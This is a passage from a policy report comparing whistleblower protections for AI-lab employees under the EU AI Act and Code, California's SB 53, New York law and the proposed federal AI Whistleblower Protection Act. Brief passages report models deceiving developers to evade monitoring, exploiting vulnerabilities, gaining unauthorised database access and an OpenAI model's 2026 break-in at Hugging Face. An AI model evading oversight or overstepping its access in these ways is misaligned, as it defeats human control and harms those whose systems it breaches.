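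The Code's drafters considered this insufficient. In the statement published with the final text, they named whistleblower protection as an example of a legal gap and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel. They said it should allow anonymous communication and give people the same rights as national channels, with response times, conditions for going public and clear rules on trade secrets. The Directive sets deadlines for national authorities, and a worker who goes public after an unsuccessful report relies on those deadlines. If she has reported only to the AI Office, it is harder to say when she may conclude that nobody has acted.

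The Commission launched a whistleblower tool for the AI Act on 24 November 2025, a little over four months after the drafters asked for one. People can use it to report suspected breaches to the AI Office in any official EU language. They can stay anonymous throughout, including when they check on progress or answer the AI Office's questions.

The tool does not by itself create the equal rights that the drafters wanted, because those depend on law and on how the AI Office handles reports. It is unclear how many people have used the tool or whether any report has led to an inquiry. The Commission could publish the number and subjects of reports without identifying anyone. The AI Office's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, and before then it could not require a company to provide documents or access to a model. A report from the tool's first eight months therefore could not immediately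 have led to formal action against a developer of general-purpose models.

### Staff outside the EU

Many of the people who build and test the leading models work in California or London. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so an engineer in San Francisco can have evidence of a breach and can send it to the AI Office.

Her protection is much less certain. The Directive has no clause on people employed outside the EU. It works through national employment protections, and a worker whose contract, employer and workplace are all Californian would have difficulty persuading a French or Irish court to hear her case. A Californian court would be unlikely to apply French or Irish whistleblower law, so she would probably have to rely on protection at home. An engineer in the company's Paris office who sent the same evidence could rely on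 French law, including the rule that the employer must justify any harm she suffered after reporting.

This is the main reason weakening the Code mattered. Commitment II.13 covered "any worker" without distinguishing by country, so a signatory would have promised the San Francisco engineer the same treatment as the Paris one. The Code could not have given her a claim in court, but the AI Office could have asked the company to account for a broken commitment. The final text also covers her, but only as part of an example.

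### When a safety worry becomes a breach

Even in Paris, the engineer has to report a breach of EU law or something she reasonably believes is one. The Act's duties on systemic risk make this easier than it was for OpenAI's staff in 2024. Companies whose models carry systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A complaint that a company has not done this work properly can therefore be a report of a legal breach.

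The clearest case is a hidden incident, such as a company telling nobody that thieves have stolen a model's weights. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An engineer who told the AI Office about the theft would be reporting an infringement. Her position would be weaker if the company had caught the thieves before they copied anything, because the duty concerns incidents that happened. The companies' paper on the third draft had objected to reporting near misses for this reason.

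Concealing a test result is also likely to qualify. If an evaluator finds that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and her manager leaves the result out of the risk assessment and releases the model in the EU, the company has arguably failed to assess and mitigate a systemic risk. Rushed testing is more debatable. The Act requires evaluation in line with the state of the art but sets no minimum length, so a company could claim that a short evaluation met the standard. The evaluator keeps her protection even if she loses that argument, as long as she had reasonable grounds for her suspicion. A written protocol that the company abandoned halfway would help to show that she did.

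Some serious concerns still fall outside EU whistleblower protection. Under the Code, companies set their own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable. If a company has tested a model thoroughly, recorded the danger honestly and decided to accept it, an employee who thinks the decision reckless may have no infringement to report. Departing from the Code is not in itself an infringement either, since a company can comply with the AI Act in other ways.

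The Act also defines systemic risk narrowly, as risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant effect on the EU market, so a harm that any ordinary chatbot could cause may not count. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company may also use a powerful model internally for months without offering it in the EU. The Code's drafters considered this case in the third draft and left open whether heavy internal use might count as placing a model on the market. An employee worried about such a model would have to decide whether to report before anyone has settled whether the Act applies to it.

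## What protection does California's SB 53 give?

An engineer in San Francisco who reports a danger has to rely mainly on Californian law, which since January 2026 has included rules written for the AI industry. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information. It also protects some of their employees when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. An older Californian statute protects people who report lawbreaking, so it covers any employee who reports a breach of the Act itself.

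### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required safety protocols before training and outside audits afterwards, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Employees could have reported noncompliance to the state's Labor Commissioner or Attorney General. The San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom, says the bill would have protected almost everyone who worked on a model, including contractors, advisers and board members, when they reported any risk of serious harm.

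Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He then commissioned the expert report that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025.

Many whistleblower laws focus on lawbreaking, so Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers "may consider" protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. According to the Public Press, the experts also favoured protecting contractors and third parties, for "stronger accountability benefits".

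Wiener had already proposed SB 53 before the report came out. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) described it that March as a slimmed-down successor to his failed bill, combining whistleblower protections with a public computing platform. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis of this early version, recorded no timely opposition. In July Wiener added transparency duties for the largest companies, based on the experts' recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Business groups then opposed the bill, and legislators narrowed it in early September. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

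### Employers and employees

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids a "frontier developer" to retaliate against covered employees. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. That is ten times the amount at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. A "large frontier developer", whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also run an anonymous reporting process.

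At first these definitions covered very few companies. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, counted two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI qualified as large. Anthropic had supported the bill, but its staff could not yet be sure from public evidence that it gave them any rights. The number of covered companies has probably risen, since newer models tend to use more computing power. But companies do not always publish how much they used, so an employee outside the training team may not know whether SB 53 applies to her employer.

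SB 53 protects reports of danger only when they come from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident can be a theft of model weights that causes injury or property loss, a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

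Nobody yet knows how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk of weight theft, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a lab's staff. A narrow reading could cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. The Institute expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety would qualify, but a court may have to decide. Until one does, a product manager who sits in on risk reviews can't be sure the law would protect her job if she reported a concern.

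The law does not cover contractors, outside red-teamers or outside auditors. The Institute notes that frontier companies often use contractors for this safety work, although a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is an employee. The law also covers only people employed under Californian law, which leaves out a company's London staff. It does not mention former employees.

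### Reporting a breach of the Act

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her company has violated the Act's transparency rules, or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The wording about danger closely resembles the standard that protects federal employees. In either case, she is protected even if she is mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable.

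The transparency rules give employees more to report than they had in 2024. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

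In Seoul, companies volunteered to publish frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its framework also breaks Californian law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The evaluator in the earlier example, whose manager leaves a worrying test result out of the public report, could have complained of a broken promise in 2024, but she can now allege that the company has misled the public about catastrophic risk. A company can still weaken its framework if it explains why.

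Employees who do not work on safety are also protected when they report a breach of this kind. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute, protects employees in every industry who report lawbreaking, and SB 53 expressly preserves it for staff who are not covered employees. An accountant at OpenAI who discovered that the company had concealed a critical safety incident would be protected if she told the Attorney General. But neither statute would protect her for reporting a dangerous model if her employer had complied with every rule.

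| | General statute (section 1102.5) | SB 53 (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Any industry | Frontier developers |
| Protected people | Any employee | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| What they may report | A violation of law, including SB 53 | A violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Recipients outside the company | A government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
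| Retaliation against relatives | Prohibited | Not mentioned |

The last row matters because couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* reproduces the general statute's ban on punishing an employee for a relative's report. Suppose a safety researcher's husband works for the same company. He can rely on that ban if she reports a violation of SB 53, but probably not if she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, since the ban concerns acts that the general statute protects.

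### More than 50 people or $1 billion

To count as a "catastrophic risk", a danger has to meet every part of a long definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work on the model, or its use or release, must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. This harm must come from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

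- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can coach people with no scientific training through making a nerve agent, correcting their mistakes as a chemist would. No website or textbook gives comparable help. Her company has followed its framework, judged the safeguards adequate and scheduled the release in two weeks. A single attack on a crowded train station could kill or seriously injure several hundred people. This danger meets SB 53's definition, so she can report it to the Attorney General before the release, even though nobody has been hurt and the company has broken no law.

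Her colleague studies a medical chatbot built on the same model. He estimates that its bad advice about drug doses will kill 200 people in the next year. These deaths are more likely than a nerve-agent attack, but they would happen one at a time, and bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct that SB 53 covers. The law therefore would not protect his report. He would need to find a law that the company had broken and rely on the general statute.

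Small changes in the facts can determine whether a danger meets the statute's definition. If the evaluator thought an attack would harm exactly 50 people, it would not qualify, because the definition requires more than 50. An attack in which a model destroyed $2 billion worth of a shipping company's data and equipment would count as an unsupervised cyberattack if the model planned and ran it alone, but not if criminals directed the model at every step. A $5 billion fall in the developer's market value would not count as property damage, because the statute excludes lost equity value.

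The requirement of a single incident is hard to justify from the public's point of view. The definition may not cover a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels at different times, an example given by the Institute for Law & AI. Legislators may have wanted a narrow law about sudden disasters and left slower harms to other rules. That would explain why the chatbot case is outside SB 53, but the colleague's report may still have no protection at all.

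An employee must also estimate the harm from an event that has not happened. The Institute fears that this will discourage reporting, since AI risks are new and hard to quantify. The California Chamber of Commerce and two trade associations objected that the terms were too subjective for a company to tell when its research would be covered, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Reasonable cause is a fairly forgiving standard, and the evaluator would not have to prove that 51 people would die. But she would have to defend the basis of her estimate in court, perhaps against the company's experts.

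The definition also excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government and harm from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. The first exclusion could be important. According to the Public Press, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all had new partnerships with the Department of Defense by the time legislators added it. An engineer's concern that a military use of her company's model might kill hundreds of civilians would not count as a catastrophic risk under the definition if that use was lawful.

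### Where reports can go, and contracts

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and officials must keep her identity and her employer's confidential during the initial review.

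The list of protected recipients does not include the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies report their critical safety incidents there. It also omits the EU's AI Office, so the San Francisco engineer who sent evidence there could not rely on SB 53. Journalists, independent experts and the public are not on the list either, no matter how serious the danger is or how long the authorities have done nothing.

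The authorities on the list may be unable to do much with a report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Attorney General may forward a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or a state agency, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. In the nerve-agent example, the evaluator might be protected from dismissal, but the release might still go ahead on schedule.

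Frontier developers may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting to the listed recipients, or enter into a contract that prevents her from making a report protected by the general statute. If SB 53 had applied to OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement, the company could not have used the agreement to stop a safety researcher from reporting to the Attorney General. It could still have used it to stop her from criticising the company in a newspaper, because the ban covers only protected disclosures.

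The Public Press points out that SB 53 does not mention companies taking back equity, but the omission may matter less than the newspaper suggests. The law prohibits retaliation without listing its forms, and cancelling a researcher's shares because she went to the Attorney General would be retaliation. This prohibition would not protect someone who lost her shares for writing a critical article.

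### The anonymous process inside the company

Large frontier developers must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can report anonymously if she believes in good faith that the company has violated the Act or poses a danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must update her every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

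The monthly updates address the most common complaint from callers to the British advice line and are more frequent than EU law requires. They can work only if the company can write to whistleblowers without knowing their names.

The quarterly briefing might not reach the board in time. If the evaluator reports the nerve-agent result a week after one briefing, the directors may not hear of it for almost three months, long after the release. A company could brief them sooner, but the statute sets no faster schedule for urgent reports. The exclusion of accused officers also applies to accused directors, so it goes further than the version of Anthropic's framework that sent complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to the board.

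The Institute for Law & AI has found that SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the reporting process than for being protected from retaliation. An employee needs only good faith to submit an anonymous report, but to win a retaliation claim she must have had reasonable cause for her belief. Suppose a junior evaluator honestly misreads an ambiguous test and reports it, and her manager works out who wrote the report and demotes her. Although she used the process as the statute allows, and the rule is meant to encourage people to raise doubts early, she has no claim under SB 53 if a court thinks her belief was unreasonable.

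Every frontier developer, large or small, must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice in the workplace and send equivalent notices to new and remote staff, or it can give all covered employees a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it. The annual notice in the EU Code's Measure 8.3, by contrast, is not compulsory.

### Taking the company to court

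An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and SB 53 sets a considerably lower standard of proof for her than for the company. She must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons if she had never reported.

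Suppose an evaluator goes to the Attorney General, and three weeks later her company dismisses her, saying she missed deadlines. She produces a message in which her manager calls her report a betrayal. The company now has to convince the court that she missed the deadlines and that it would have dismissed her for them anyway, perhaps by showing that it had dismissed others for similar delays. If it dismissed her for both the report and the deadlines, it will probably lose unless its evidence about the deadlines is very strong.

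This would have helped someone like Ryan Beiermeister, the dismissed OpenAI executive, but she probably would not have qualified. Her reported objections concerned sexual content and child safety, not a single incident that kills more than 50 people.

A whistleblower can also ask a court for a temporary order, for example to keep her job while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. It does not stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. Someone who depends on a work visa or has unvested shares may value such an order more than compensation two years later.

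Lawyers disagree about how much money a whistleblower could recover under SB 53. The law allows attorney's fees if she wins, but its new sections do not list damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and of a proper time limit for claims, and predicts litigation over what relief is available. The Institute for Law & AI, however, writes that a successful whistleblower would be entitled to damages. The statute's remedies are in addition to those in other state laws, which supports the Institute's view, but an employee's lawyer would have to argue the point.

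The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation of the Labor Code's whistleblower protections. That is less than 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue, since a company needs more than $500 million in revenue to count as large. SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty applies to failures such as misleading the public or breaking a framework, but not to retaliation. A lawsuit is a much greater threat to a company than the fine because it attracts publicity and brings documents into the open.

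### The late amendments

The final version of SB 53 protects far fewer people than the early drafts would have. The Public Press compared the texts and reported in December 2025 that legislators had replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The final version covers only employees responsible for critical safety risks. The Assembly committee confirms that legislators dropped contractors, and says they narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Legislators also removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

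Two groups that had supported early drafts told the newspaper they were disappointed. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in technology cases, said narrowing the group of protected employees threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency organisation, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a safety problem would do enough damage to qualify.

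It is unclear who wrote the changes. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower protections, but withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener's office acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". This does not show that either organization asked for the narrower definition.

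Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gives the clearest defence of the narrow definition. He told the newspaper that AI companies had worried about staff revealing proprietary information, and that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly. The sponsors wanted to protect the public while taking the companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. The Institute for Law & AI regrets the result but acknowledges a practical argument for the narrow definition. The people responsible for safety incidents are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed.

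The worry about trade secrets is weaker here than it was for the Right to warn letter, because SB 53 protects disclosures only to officials and people inside the company, and it exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. A contractor could tell the Attorney General about a dangerous test without telling a competitor. Protecting contractors could still lead to more investigations of companies, and officials might pass sensitive material on, but covered employees' reports carry the same risks. It also seems unfair to protect an employee who tests a model for dangerous abilities but not a contractor running the same test beside her.

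Business groups objected on different grounds, even after the September amendments. They argued that California already had robust whistleblower law, that tying protection to illegal acts made its limits clear, and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They cited, among others, a Labor Code section on unsafe working conditions. But that section does not cover a model that could help someone poison a railway station, because the danger is outside the developer's workplace. Bommasani and colleagues had identified this gap three months earlier, and the general whistleblower statute does not fill it.

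Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about safety practices that may be legal. The Public Press replied that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways had done this for years, and that they cover contractors, as California's health care law also does. The comparison supports the critics on who should be protected, but Wiener has a better case on which reports are protected, since California's general whistleblower statute covers only reports of lawbreaking.

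SB 53 uses four types of critical safety incident to define which employees qualify for protection. The matters those employees may report include a foreseeable danger from a catastrophic risk and any breach of the Act. The newspaper incorrectly states that employees can report only the four incident types, three of which require that someone has already been hurt, and its comparison table marks reports made before harm as unprotected. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the law protected people who report before harm occurs, he answered "before or after", which matches the text. The error does not affect the investigation's finding about who lost protection.

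### The first year

There are no official figures yet on how employees have used SB 53. Reports from covered employees are exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027. It will give anonymised totals for the reports the Attorney General has reviewed, but will leave out those that went only to managers or through a company's internal process, where the British evidence suggests most people start. A drop in the totals could mean either that companies had become safer or that employees had become more afraid.

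*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the first major review of SB 53 and looks at the law's wider transparency system. It describes the law as a way of generating evidence for future policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The review treats several basic choices as still open, including which companies such laws should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. It concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

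Several contributors have inside knowledge of the law, so the review is well informed but not fully independent. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the group behind the 2025 California Report and now works at Anthropic. Another contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

Ziosi and colleagues also note that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 is a useful case for testing the statute.

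Under SB 53, a covered OpenAI engineer who foresaw the break-in could have pointed out that the law lists evading a developer's control among the kinds of conduct it covers. She would have struggled to show enough harm, because a break-in at one company is unlikely to injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. She could have argued that the same weakness might let a model attack a hospital network, but a court would have had to decide whether that was reasonable. She would probably have done better to report a violation of the law. OpenAI must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight, and it must comply with that framework. If she knew that the test had departed from the framework, she could have reported that without estimating casualties.

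The company might not have had to report the break-in to the state as a critical safety incident. Loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can qualify without injury, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. These limits also reduce what employees can report, since a company commits no violation by keeping quiet about an incident it had no duty to report.

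By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law binds, but not the definition of "covered employee". Legislators may revisit the three definitions that year, though Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update the law.

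## What have Congress and other states proposed or passed?

SB 53 protects people employed in California. Other laws may protect an engineer doing the same work in New York or Texas, depending on what she reports and where she works.

### The patchwork

In almost every US state, a private employer can dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids, so a whistleblower is protected only if a statute covers her. Congress has tended to write those statutes one industry at a time, after a disaster. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud against shareholders, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act.

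AI company staff can sometimes use these laws. Dodd-Frank may apply if a company breaks securities law when it markets its technology or seeks investors, according to the National Whistleblower Center's campaign page *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. An engineer who knew that her employer had lied to investors about a model's safety tests might be protected. She would have no securities violation to report if the company had told investors the truth and released a dangerous model.

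New York's general whistleblower law fills much of this gap. Until 2022, section 740 of the state's Labor Law protected a worker only if her employer had broken a law and the breach endangered the public. It now protects her if she reasonably believes that a practice is illegal or that it poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Section 740 applies to every industry and covers former employees and individual contractors, so a contractor who tests models in Manhattan has protection that SB 53 does not give a contractor in San Francisco.

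Section 740 protects a worker who reports to a supervisor or a public body, but not one who goes to a journalist. Before she approaches a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when she reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or that her supervisor already knows and will not act.

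Illinois has had a rule similar to New York's since January 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states. The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects workers who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Connecticut has a law that directly addresses internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

### New York's call for insiders

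In 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked people who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq reports that she cited cybersecurity, economic and broader safety risks. It advises companies to check that their internal channels work, since staff may now take concerns to the state that they once raised internally.

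The portal gives workers a place to report concerns, and section 740 limits what their employer can do to them afterwards. But an engineer who reports to the Attorney General before telling anyone at work could lose her protection under section 740, unless an exception applies. Confidentiality reduces the risk that her employer will find out but doesn't remove it.

The Attorney General also needs a legal basis for acting on a complaint. She already enforces New York's data-security law and can seek civil remedies under the federal law against computer hacking. From 1 January 2027 she will enforce the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents.

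The RAISE Act will still help employees, although neither of those duties concerns how a company treats its staff. Section 740 protects reports of lawbreaking, so a New York engineer who reveals that her company hid a safety incident will be reporting a violation, without having to show how dangerous the incident was. Any duties that Illinois places on developers, through SB 315 or another bill, would help employees there in the same way, even without a whistleblower clause.

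### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main proposal in Congress is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House has a companion bill. The Institute for Law & AI traces the proposal to the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers, and Grassley's office cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for it in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

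The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover far more people than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in any role at almost any business, since it sets no threshold for revenue or computing power. Its definition of AI excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors and map navigation, but the bill would probably protect a hospital technician who reported that the hospital's AI tool kept missing tumours.

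These people could report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability", which is any lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. For example, a contractor who found an unreleased model's weights on a server with no password could tell the FBI without having to show that anyone had taken them. The bill would protect insiders who report such lapses, whereas the Seoul commitments treated insiders as people who might steal the weights.

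An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The worker need only reasonably believe that one of these has occurred.

The bill would protect a worker who reports to a federal regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could report to her supervisor or to "another individual working for the employer" who she reasonably believes can deal with the problem. It is unclear whether that phrase includes board members, who may not ordinarily count as working for the company. The Right to warn signatories wanted a way to report to the board, and Leopold Aschenbrenner had sent his memo on OpenAI's security to its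 board. The bill does not protect disclosures to the public.

### "Substantial and specific danger"

The standard comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most federal employees, so courts have had decades to interpret it. In one case, the Interior Department dismissed Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, after she told the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. The appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was, and found in 2010 that her warning met the standard.

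An engineer would have a good case under that test if an AI system had twice put too much chlorine into a town's water and her company had set no date for a fix. A colleague who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast would have a weak case, because he can't identify a particular harm or say when it might happen. Unlike SB 53, the federal standard would not require either of them to predict more than 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues think it suits the uncertain risks of frontier AI better for this reason. But the test also considers how soon the harm might happen, which could weaken the case of people whose main worry is a model that does not exist yet.

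Federal employees are protected for reporting the danger alone, whereas the AI bill also requires that the employer failed to respond appropriately. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) urges Congress to delete this condition. Its objections are that no other federal whistleblower law has such a requirement, that the bill does not define an appropriate response, and that courts would need years to settle the meaning. A company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the whistleblower had no protection.

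They overstate the whistleblower's burden when they write that she would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. Since the bill protects reasonable beliefs, she could be wrong about either and still win. The bill's wording would cause more trouble for people who report early. If the engineer tells her manager about the chlorine on the afternoon she discovers it, the company has not yet had time to respond. If it dismissed her the next morning, it could argue that there had been no inadequate response for her to report. Most callers to the British advice line had first reported to their manager, and the wording protects that kind of report least clearly.

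The first half of the definition also covers only federal law, while most of the new rules on AI safety come from the states. A breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would not count as an AI violation unless it also involved a federal offence or a mishandled danger. Gitau and colleagues want the definition to include state laws on AI. This would matter most to someone who works in a state with weak whistleblower law for a company that has broken Californian rules.

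*What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, proposes that the Act also protect workers who report that a company circumvented its internal protocols. This would have covered OpenAI staff who thought the company had rushed its tests of GPT-4o. It would also give companies a reason to write vaguer protocols, since workers could not report a breach of a rule the company never wrote.

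### Remedies and deadlines

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and she had not delayed it in bad faith, she could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. Each side would face the same standard of proof as under SB 53. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

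A worker could lose her chance to sue by missing the bill's deadline for complaints. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years, but that limit applies to lawsuits, and she can sue only after complaining to the department. For complaints, the bill borrows the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days. If that limit also applies, a worker who first consults a lawyer in the fourth month may already be too late to complain or sue. Congress could prevent this by writing a longer deadline for complaints into the bill.

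The aviation procedure also has the advantage that the department can order a company to reinstate a worker once it finds reasonable cause to believe her, and the company's objections do not suspend the order. Gitau and colleagues treat such protection as missing from the bill, and want courts to be able to protect a whistleblower's job while her case continues. The department's power to reinstate workers would help only if it investigated promptly. OSHA, the department's workplace-safety agency, handles these complaints, and it failed to follow up David Lochridge's complaint about OceanGate.

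Workers could not sign these rights away, and employers could not force them to arbitrate their claims. Many American employment contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator, whose hearings are usually closed to the public. Under the bill, a dismissed engineer could insist on a public trial, where her lawyers could question the managers who had ignored her warning. The bill would not stop a company from starting an arbitration of its own, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams, although a company that did so to punish a protected report would risk a retaliation claim.

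The bill offers whistleblowers no rewards, unlike the SEC's programme. The National Whistleblower Center explains that Congress usually creates rewards when it passes rules for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

### Two attempts at a shortcut

The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, which Grassley does not chair. Twenty-two groups wrote to its chairman, Bill Cassidy, in June 2025 to support the bill. A year later it had not become law, and its sponsors looked for other ways to enact it.

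In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them. Amendments are easy to file, and the Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists more than 80 to the defence bill. The Senate ordered each "to lie on the table", which leaves it available for later without giving it a vote.

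In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. On 5 November 2026, Legal 500 still described the bill as pending. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a sponsor would have to introduce it again.

Much of the published criticism comes from people who want a stronger bill. On the Lawfare podcast episode *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock said he saw no giveaway to industry in the bill and that at most it did not go far enough. Companies could still object to the range of recipients. A worker could give an unreleased model's test results to any member of Congress, and the bill has no rules on how recipients must handle trade secrets. SB 53 at least requires California's Attorney General to consider trade secrets before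 passing a report on. The business groups that opposed SB 53 could also repeat their claim that existing law is enough, but that claim is weaker at the federal level, where no general statute protects private-sector whistleblowers.

### Three gaps in the federal proposals

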